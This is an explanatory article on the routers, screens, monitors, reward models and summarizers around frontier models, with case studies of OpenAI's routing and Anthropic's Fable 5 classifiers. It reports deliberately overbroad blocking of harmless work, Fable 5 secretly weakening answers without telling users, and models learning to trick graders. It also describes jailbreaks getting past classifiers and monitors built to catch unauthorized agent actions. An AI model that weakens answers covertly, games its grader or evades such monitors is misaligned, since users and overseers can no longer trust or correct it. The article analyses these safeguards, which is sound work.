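# Alignment of the auxiliary models around a frontier model: routers, screens, monitors, reward models and summarizers

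## The models around a frontier model and how their errors are counted

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. People rarely use one by itself, because the chatbots and coding agents sold under its name also contain smaller or separate models that choose which model answers, block requests, check answers and actions, or condense long text. Other models scored the frontier model's answers during training. The *headline model* is the one whose name the product carries, and an *auxiliary model* is any other model that shapes what the system does, at run time or in training. A *configuration* is the exact set of models, versions, thresholds, prompts and fallback rules that serves a user. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells the model behind Claude Fable 5 in two configurations.

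Most published safety testing covers only the headline model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main content-safety evaluations ran without the safeguards that surround the model in use, and the tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) measured one of several layers of defence. This is a reasonable way to learn how the model itself behaves, but it doesn't show what reaches the user after the other components have acted.

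### One request, from router to summary

For example, a programmer might tell a coding agent to update a payment library, run the tests and report what broke. The route described below for this request combines designs that AI developers and researchers have published. A real product may lack some of the parts or order them differently.

A *router* acts first and decides which model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit cue, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals that included when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. The router writes none of the answer, but its choice limits how good the answer can be. Its errors are hard to see from outside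 because the programmer gets only one answer and has nothing to compare it with. Fortune (2025) reported that many users took GPT-5 for a single model. These users have no reason to suspect a router and are unlikely to switch models, so the switching signal probably undercounts the router's mistakes.

The request then meets an *input screen*, which is either a *guard model* (a classifier that labels text as allowed or not) or a *probe*. A probe is a small classifier that reads the headline model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token, or fragment of text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the simplest version before improving on it for Google's Gemini models. Write x₁ to xₙ for the activations at each of a request's n tokens, all from one middle layer of the model, and w for a list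 of weights that the probe learned from labelled examples. Then:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The system acts when the score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, passes a set threshold. The probe adds almost no computation because the frontier model already computes the activations, whereas having a second language model of similar ability read every request could double the computation. However, developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of the model it reads, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry body's survey of current practice.

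When a screen flags a request, the system can refuse it or hand it to a less capable model, called a *fallback*. Screens also check material that the headline model is about to read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans files, web pages and command output for planted instructions before the company's coding agent reads them. If the probe flags something, it adds a warning to what the agent reads but doesn't block anything. A programmer would notice a refusal at once and might complain, though a silent fallback is easier to miss. Someone whose harmful request gets through doesn't complain.

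An *output monitor* judges the headline model's answer. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this setup. The headline model gives answer y to request x with probability p(y|x). The monitor, called a guard model, reads both and gives a probability p(s=1|x,y) that the pair is safe. The user receives y with that probability and a fixed refusal otherwise. This guard can only withhold answers, and it has to wait for the whole answer before judging it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative from Anthropic, the *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer in batches as the headline model writes it. It also reads the request, because some answers look harmless on their own.

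When an agent acts on the programmer's request, its actions also go through an *action classifier*, an output monitor that allows or blocks each action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but withholds the agent's explanations, so that a plausible excuse cannot get an action approved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors for GPT-6 Astra that read the model's reasoning as well as its actions and stop work that looks unauthorized. OpenAI runs them on all of the model's tool use in its external deployment. Reasoning can reveal an intention that isn't clear from the action alone, so each design can catch things that the other misses.

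A wrongly approved command runs, but who notices a wrongly blocked one depends on the product. In Anthropic's design, a blocked agent receives the denial and looks for a safer way, and the system turns to the human only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session, so the programmer may never hear of a false alarm. OpenAI may ask a user of ChatGPT or of its coding agent Codex to review the action, but a task that arrives through the API stops. The company warns that this will sometimes happen to legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

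The last component is a *summarizer*, a model (or a separate call to the same model) that condenses text. A programmer may see a summary of the headline model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers, a different model produces these summaries, the headline model never receives them, and no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers therefore can't check a summary against the original. Other summaries are for the headline model itself. In *context compaction*, a summary replaces an agent's long history so that the agent can keep working, and an instruction that the summary leaves out no longer guides the agent. The programmer discovers the omission, if at all, when the agent violates that instruction.

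### What training leaves behind

The *reward model* had finished its work before the programmer typed anything. It takes a request and a candidate answer and returns a score, and training then makes the headline model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well. Flaws in the score therefore affect the headline model's behaviour. Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that learns to pad its answers because needlessly long ones score well. OpenAI describes a worse case, in which a model may learn to trick a fallible grader because a successful trick earns a high reward. Users cannot recognise the reward model's error as such, because by the time they see it, it has become a habit of the headline model.

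Run-time components make errors on single requests, and a developer can move a threshold or switch off a screen without retraining the headline model. Errors from a training component, such as a reward model, enter the headline model's weights, so they can appear in any configuration that contains the model, long after the reward model has gone out of use. A developer can respond quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that this affects outputs less than further training does.

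The two groups are not completely separate. A compaction error lasts for the rest of a session. If a developer trains the headline model on an output monitor's verdicts, the monitor changes from a run-time component into a training component, and its mistakes become part of the training signal.

### Counting the errors

Screens and monitors commonly return a score, and the system flags any item that scores above a *threshold*. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the system flags. The *false negative rate* is the share of harmful items that it lets through, and *recall* is the share of harmful items that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both recall and the false positive rate, so neither is very informative without the other.

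AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Two guards with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the threshold used in practice. For example, guard A might rank 90% of harmful requests above every harmless one and scatter the rest evenly among the harmless, while guard B ranks every harmful request above 95% of the harmless ones and below the other 5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1%, guard A catches about 90% of harmful requests and guard B catches none.

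The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful. In an invented example, a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its input screen has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Invented example | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

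About one flag in twelve is correct. Perfect recall would raise the share of correct flags only from 8% to 9%, while a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise it to 47%. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from email security. A team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, with the same recall and false positive rate, sends its analysts about 500 legitimate emails along with 450 phishing ones.

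Developers choose thresholds with this in mind. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. A false alarm on a harmless question that resembles an attack counted less than half as much as a miss. Cunningham and colleagues instead tuned several of their classifiers to a target of flagging 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection. In a trial on live traffic, their final system flagged 0.05%, or 500 in a million. This is a share of all traffic and gives little information about misses. In the invented example, a screen that flagged only 500 requests would miss at least half of the harmful ones.

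Both teams also use a *cascade*, in which a classifier that needs little compute reads everything and passes suspicious items to a slower, more accurate one instead of refusing them. False alarms at the first stage therefore do less harm. Suppose a second classifier rereads the 10,890 flagged requests above and upholds 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 855 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so nearly two in three of the remaining flags are correct. Recall falls from 90% to 85.5%, because the second stage wrongly clears 45 of the 900 harmful requests the first had caught. It can't catch the 100 that the first stage missed, since it never reads them. Kramár and colleagues refer only requests with uncertain scores, in the middle of the range. Consulting a language model on about 8% of requests gave them a lower weighted error than using the probe or the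 language model alone, though with wide error bars.

Each of these error rates holds only for the data it was measured on. Bista and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 score emails for phishing and used one part of their collection to pick a threshold, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. The rate was 4% on another part of the same collection. The model had returned only eleven distinct scores, which left few places to put a threshold. A stricter method lowered the rate to 0.8% but also lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. Input length alone can also make a classifier fail. Kramár and colleagues found that a simple averaging probe missed 14% of short attack prompts but 99% of attacks inside very long ones, because a few harmful lines barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

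### Two senses of misalignment

An auxiliary model can be misaligned because it makes errors at the task its developer gave it, as when a screen for weapons questions blocks a question about fertilizing tomatoes. It can also be misaligned because it does the wrong task well. For example, a router that perfectly predicts which of two answers a user will prefer will have excellent measured accuracy, but if users prefer to hear that they are right, it will keep choosing the model that agrees with them.

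Error rates measure how often a component fails at its task, but they can miss entirely that the task is the wrong one, because the test labels follow the task as the developer wrote it. A vaccine researcher's blocked question counts as a correct flag if the task is to flag detailed discussion of pathogens, but as a false positive if the task is to keep dangerous help from people who would misuse it. Whether a component errs or has the wrong task can depend on a sentence in a policy document, so it helps to settle that sentence before counting errors. More data or a better threshold helps a classifier that errs, but greater accuracy at the wrong task may only make the harm more consistent.

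Here, "misaligned" means that what a component does fits poorly with what the system is for. The term doesn't imply that the component has goals, so it can apply even to a probe, which is just a list of weights. Inaccuracy and misalignment are hardest to tell apart from outside in reward models, because a score that misjudges honesty and a score that accurately measures popularity can leave the headline model with the same habit.

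## OpenAI's routing of ChatGPT and Codex requests

Since August 2025, OpenAI has routed requests between models to save computation on easy questions, give distressed users more careful answers, and keep a strong coding model away from suspected hackers. In each case, a user could pick one model and receive an answer from another.

### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, the router chose between a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. Smaller "mini" versions handled requests after a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI planned to merge these capabilities into a single model in the near future.

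The router's choice affected safety as well as quality. On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe answers 99.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 93.4%, so these prompts were about thirteen times as likely to succeed against the fast model. OpenAI reported the two results separately, but someone using the automatic setting faced a mixture. If the router sent a share q of such prompts to the reasoning model, the failure rate would be:

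failure rate = q × 0.5% + (1 − q) × 6.6%

This is about 3.6% if q is one half. The relevant q is the share for jailbreak prompts, which may differ a lot from the share for ordinary traffic.

The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the automatic switcher had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some queries had failed to reach the reasoning model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*. Altman also promised to adjust the decision boundary, the rule that divides requests between the models, so the breakdown probably wasn't the only problem. VentureBeat described users' examples of basic errors, including a failure to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11. The switcher's failure may not explain all of them.

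OpenAI restored GPT-4o, the earlier default model, for paying users, and on August 12 it let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". The technology site The Decoder noted that hovering over the Regenerate button now also showed which model had answered.

Some users suspected that OpenAI was using the router to push them onto cheaper models. Altman's figures suggest otherwise. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. A subscriber who used to pick a reasoning model for everything could still have ended up with less reasoning. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, that the router might send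 parts of one query to different models, which would explain contradictions within an answer, but couldn't confirm this.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for users of the free plan and Go, its cheapest subscription. These users then got the fast model by default and had to select reasoning from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) said the change was "to maximize choice". The Decoder, citing WIRED, reported that according to a source, the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that these users preferred the ordinary chat experience. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* stressed the savings. These explanations are compatible. So few free users had selected reasoning by hand before the router was introduced that removing it probably reversed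 most of the increase in their use of reasoning.

If the source is right, the router may have been doing its stated job of sending hard questions to a slower, better model, while doing badly on a measure the company cared about. Retraining it to keep people on the site would have improved that measure but made the answers worse.

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching after the rollback, and since June 2026 they have had a setting that controls whether the fast "Instant" option may switch to "Medium" reasoning. Usage limits can also change which model responds. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who ran out of GPT-5.4 Thinking, without listing it in the model menu. A model's configuration can change even when its name stays the same. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned on its "Extended" setting, and it didn't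 restore the earlier level until February 4.

### Sensitive conversations

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI reported in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better in its tests.

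OpenAI began testing the system later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to "strong reactions to 4o responses" in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley said that the system routed each message separately, that a switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The last point suggests that the complaint was partly about the switch being hidden, but it only partly addresses that complaint, since a user has to suspect a switch before asking about it.

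OpenAI had a reasonable case for overriding the user's choice. Someone in a crisis may have picked a model months earlier for its friendly tone, without thinking about how it would handle an emergency. But a sudden change of manner during a painful conversation could feel like a rejection, especially without an explanation. Whether the override is worth it depends partly on how often the detector misclassifies ordinary sadness as acute distress, and OpenAI gave no error rate in its announcement.

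On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, and reported that it now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did. The router then began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant instead if the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. That figure covers only the model's answers, so it doesn't show how many distressed users the detector missed.

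OpenAI had replaced the reasoning model as the destination for distressed users two months before the December rollback, so Gizmodo was wrong to describe the rollback as the end of routing them to that model. The Decoder more cautiously reported the loss of routing to models designed for such situations. If OpenAI's claim about the fast model was right, the December change may have made little difference in a crisis for free users whose default was already that model.

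### Suspected cyber misuse in Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at such work. OpenAI expected to reroute very little traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale.

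Attackers and defenders use the same techniques, so OpenAI launched a programme for legitimate work alongside the model. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the programme, in which individuals could verify their identity and companies could request access for a whole team.

At first the checks applied mainly to whole accounts. A flagged user could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex, even for work unrelated to security, and regain it by joining Trusted Access. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme wouldn't suit everyone and planned to move to request-level checks in most cases. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), by the end of April a single flag rerouted only the flagged request, but repeated flags could reroute all of a user's requests until the user completed verification or the restriction expired.

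Account-level checks can catch someone who spreads an attack over many innocent-looking requests. However, they also concentrate false alarms on particular people, and this can happen even when the false positive rate across all traffic is very low. In an invented example, an account loses access after three flags in a week, and each developer sends 500 harmless requests that week. An ordinary developer whose requests trigger false alarms 0.1% of the time has about a 1.4% chance of losing access. A security researcher's requests look more like attacks, and if they trigger false alarms 2% of the time, the researcher's chance of losing access is above 99%.

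Early users had trouble discovering the switch. When OpenAI wrote its documentation, only the latest alpha version of Codex's command-line program displayed a message about rerouting, with other versions due to follow within days. On February 12, a subscriber who noticed slower and different answers turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named as the responding model. *Ask HN* (2026), the subscriber's post on the forum Hacker News, adds that the rerouting later returned even though the subscriber had verified their identity.

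Some of the early flags may have come from a bug. In a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, a user wrote that a bug had mistakenly flagged people for cyber abuse and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. On OpenAI's forum, a user in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" that locked people out.

Notices in the program and the model's name in API logs later made rerouting easier to spot, but they didn't make the classifier more accurate. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Vaughan (2026) found dozens of reported false positives on the project's public issue tracker. Complaints continued from May to July 2026, according to Vaughan, and came from game designers as well as security professionals. Some of the July complaints concerned Codex's separate reviewer of agent actions. These reports can't establish an error rate because nobody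 knows how many harmless users were flagged and didn't complain.

The original pair of models is no longer available in Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, according to the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*. A June 2026 OpenAI help page describes a different arrangement for GPT-5.6. Codex shows a notice when a request needs additional safety checks. The user can wait, or may get the option to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models silently. If the answer fails the check, the user sees a notice that the content can't be shown.

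This lets users see what is happening, but a harmless user may now get a delay or no answer where the old system gave a weaker answer. Account-level checks also remain, so after many requests that look risky, the extra check can temporarily run on every request from the account, whatever its subject. OpenAI planned to share these checks between Codex and ChatGPT, so activity in one could slow down the other.

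OpenAI treats software that calls its models directly more harshly. As of November 2026, the API for its most cyber-capable models returned errors and could suspend access when suspicious activity passed a threshold, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. If a customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, one user's activity can lead OpenAI to suspend the whole organization's access.

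### Measuring whether a safety router helps

A router that lowers harm may still be worse than giving everyone the safest model available, so researchers compare routers with the best single model in the pool. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found that the result depends heavily on how researchers identify that model. The study used public test results to examine routers that choose among many models by predicted harm. It did not measure OpenAI's routers, but the same problem could affect a test of any router.

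LLMRouterBench, a major routing benchmark, compares routers that had no access to the test answers with the single model that did best on the test data. This favors the single model, because a developer would have to choose one using past data.

Suppose model A answers harmfully 5% of the time on the training requests and model B 10%. On a new category of requests, A's rate rises to 30% and B's to 12%. A developer relying on the training results would have chosen A and got the 30% rate. A router with a 20% rate is ten percentage points better than A but eight points worse than B, which the developer had no reason to choose. The model chosen on the test data can never do worse there than the one chosen in advance, because it is the best in the pool on those requests.

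Bhatti and Vaddina measured this advantage on 393 harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public set of test results for 44 models. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges did. When they split the requests at random, choosing the single model on the test data lowered its measured harm by 0.3 to 3 percentage points. When they held out whole categories for testing, the advantage rose to between 4.5 and 11.3 percentage points. A random split puts every kind of request in both the training and test data, so the model that looked safest in training usually stays near the top, but a new category can change the ranking.

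A companion run on held-out categories shows how this reverses the verdict on the router. The table gives average rates of harmful answers.

| Models in the pool | Single model chosen on test data | Router | Single model chosen on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

In every comparison, the router does better than the model a developer could have chosen in advance but worse than the model chosen in hindsight. Even a perfect router could only have tied with the model chosen in hindsight, because in each test set at least one of the 44 models happened to give no harmful answers.

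The router's wins mostly don't come from routing. Bhatti and Vaddina let it blend two predictions for each model i:

score of model i on request x = λ × pᵢ(x) + (1 − λ) × p̄ᵢ

pᵢ(x) is the predicted chance that model i answers request x harmfully, and p̄ᵢ is its average over many requests. The router sends the request to the model with the lowest score. It uses only the prediction for that request when λ is 1, and only the average when λ is 0, in which case every request goes to the same model. Tuning λ on the training requests gave 0 in every fold (a division of the data into training and test requests) for pools of three, five and 44 models, and in four of five folds for pools of two.

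The predictions explain this. On new categories, their average AUROC was only 0.65, compared with 0.86 on a random split, where the router had already seen similar requests. Sending a request away from the generally safest model helps only if the alternative is safer on that particular request. The difference in harm between a router and a fixed model is:

router's harm − fixed model's harm = −ρ × ε

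In this equation, ρ is the share of requests that the router sends elsewhere, and ε is how much safer the alternatives are on those requests. When weak predictions make ε negative, the router does best by sending no requests elsewhere (ρ = 0). An average over many requests is steadier than a prediction about one, so it can still identify a good model to use for every request. Using one model for every request accounted for 98% of the router's average gain in pools of two models and all of it in larger pools. In most pools, that model was also the one a developer would have picked from the training data, so the typical gain was zero.

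Routing worked when the test requests resembled the training ones. On random splits, the router often used several models and beat even the single model chosen in hindsight, by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points on average, so a developer with stable traffic could benefit. But people trying to get around a safeguard have good reason to try new kinds of requests, so the held-out categories are a better guide to misuse.

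The size of the hindsight advantage is less certain than its direction. With all 44 models, it was 0.113 when either judge could label an answer harmful, but only 0.012 under one judge alone. Removing copyright requests also reduced the difference between held-out and random splits from 0.041 to 0.011 in pools of two. Three of the seven sets of safety tests met the preregistered criterion. On LLMRouterBench's own results, choosing the best of all 20 models in hindsight carried no penalty, so the practice can be harmless in the setting the benchmark was built for.

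A comparison of harm rates doesn't show how often a fixed model refuses harmless requests. The least harmful of the 44 models refused them at 1.62 times the median rate, so giving everyone that model would lower harm partly by turning away more people with legitimate questions.

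## The safety classifiers of Claude Fable 5

OpenAI used fallback in Codex for one kind of misuse and expected it to affect very little traffic. Anthropic relied on fallback more heavily when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners, beginning with organizations that defend critical software. The general public got Fable 5, which has extra classifiers that hand requests in certain fields to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

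### How the classifiers work

Anthropic was most worried about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, where it believed the model could give attackers real help. Other classifiers screened for work on developing frontier AI models and for *distillation*, which here means collecting Claude's answers on a large scale to train a competing model.

For cybersecurity, Fable 5 has a cascade of two classifiers, a probe and a separate language model. The language model takes the probe's verdict into account when deciding whether to block a conversation. To train the language model, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most, and added attacks generated by its own automated systems. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because these make widespread abuse possible.

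A set of written rules, which Anthropic calls the classifier's constitution, defines what a classifier should block and what it should allow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company develops training data from these rules and retrains the classifier when they change. Any mistake in the rules therefore carries over to the classifier.

Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, a practice that its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, a plainly harmful request scores 0.9, and a jailbreak can lower that score by 0.4. A threshold of 0.6 would let the disguised request through at 0.5, while a threshold of 0.3 would still block it. The lower threshold would also block a harmless debugging question that scores 0.35. Anthropic made the margin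 much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in biology it blocked almost all queries. Building more precise classifiers would have delayed the public release by weeks or months.

The effect of a false alarm depends on the product. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers the request instead, and the user sees a notice naming that model. A program that calls Fable 5 through the API gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has set up a fallback.

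In its launch post, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, and it counts sessions rather than requests. If every session had 20 requests and flags fell at random, flagging one request in 400 would affect about 5% of sessions. Real flags fall mostly on people who work in the restricted fields, so a biologist could have lost access to Fable 5 in nearly every session despite the low average.

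Anthropic reports that an automated attacker that could restart and rewind conversations got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their default safeguards. The launch post cites more than 1,000 hours of work in a bug bounty that produced no *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks most or all tasks in a field. According to the system card, those hours went mostly into attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, which used the same language-model classifier but a different probe. The Opus 4.8 competition drew about 100,000 attempts. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000, none of which succeeded. The larger competition is useful evidence about Fable 5's safeguards, although it tested a different model and probe.

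### Weakened answers without a notice

The safeguard for frontier AI development worked differently at first. If someone asked for help with infrastructure for training large models, for example, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic limited how useful the answer was without telling the user. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the only disclosure was a paragraph in the 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

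The company worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical restriction would keep it from helping the people most willing to break those terms.

Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the imbalance of power, because Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering others. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the view that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. A visible notice would address Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's, which is about the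 restriction itself.

Anthropic announced a reversal the next day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. It could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. The company said that choosing the invisible safeguard was the wrong trade-off, apologized, and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

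Anthropic's original reasoning has some merit, since each notice gives an attacker a hint about which wording to change. But secrecy also prevented users from reporting mistakes. A researcher who received a deliberately poor answer could not tell it from an ordinary poor answer, and might have built on it. The claim of very few false positives therefore depended entirely on Anthropic's own measurements. According to the statement, as quoted in the Hacker News thread *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, keeping the visible version robust would mean more false positives while the company improved its classifiers.

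### The June suspension

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

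Anthropic disputed that this was serious. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had unlocked only borderline, routine defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow bypass would halt essentially all new releases. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

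The classifier failed at its task, because Anthropic had meant it to block this behaviour. The danger of the failure depends on how much the answers added to what an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence on that point, though the company has a strong interest in the outcome. The comparison also covers only what the researchers demonstrated, so it gives less assurance about what a more determined person could have extracted. The government's side is harder to assess because its letter gave no specific details of its concern.

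Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. US government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The 99% figure is encouraging, but Anthropic had trained the classifier to catch that technique, so the result is little evidence of how well it would catch the next one. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so outsiders can't tell how much programmers' work was disrupted to close a gap that the company considered minor.

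Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Severity would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different offensive tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion.

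### Retuning from August to November

The biology classifier changed most in August. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe in detail which harmless uses were exempt, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results or understand symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic didn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

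An 85% fall in fallbacks is compatible with very different changes in accuracy. Suppose the old classifier flagged 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and the new one flags 150 in total. The new one might still catch all 100 harmful requests and flag only 50 harmless ones, which would be an excellent result. But it might instead catch only 50 harmful requests and flag 100 harmless ones, which would make the model much easier to misuse. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no false negative rate.

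Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, because the model was more capable, and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because the card defines a false positive as a block that the classifier is "not intended" to make, which excludes harmless requests inside the safety margin. In August, Anthropic had called those requests false positives. Under the September definition, a company could widen the margin, block more harmless work and still report fewer false positives.

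Users seem to have encountered fewer blocks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. It also reported an 85% reduction for biology, but this is probably the same improvement seen in August, since Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards for Fable 5.1.

The September rules also allowed everyone to use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in source code, but still banned writing exploits. Much of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June was close to the newly permitted use. An answer that had counted as a missed attack therefore became acceptable within three months, mainly because Anthropic had changed its policy.

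Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, describes the same basic arrangement. One model serves both products, and organizations can apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rules for all Fable models. Requests about biology, chemistry or frontier AI development may fall back to Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are refused, with no fallback. After a switch, the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user changes it back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation.

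According to the help page, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks. The page says it does this for biology, distillation and frontier AI development because its false positive rates are lowest in those categories. Anthropic evidently measures the rates by category, but the page doesn't give them. The figures in its announcements, from the 5% of sessions to the 85% reduction, measure how often the system intervenes, so users can't work out from them what share of harmless requests the classifiers flag or what share of harmful ones they miss.

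### Benchmark scores from two models

Fallback also made Fable 5 difficult to test. Outside evaluators had no access to Mythos 5, so they had to decide how to score questions that Fable 5 didn't answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares their choices.

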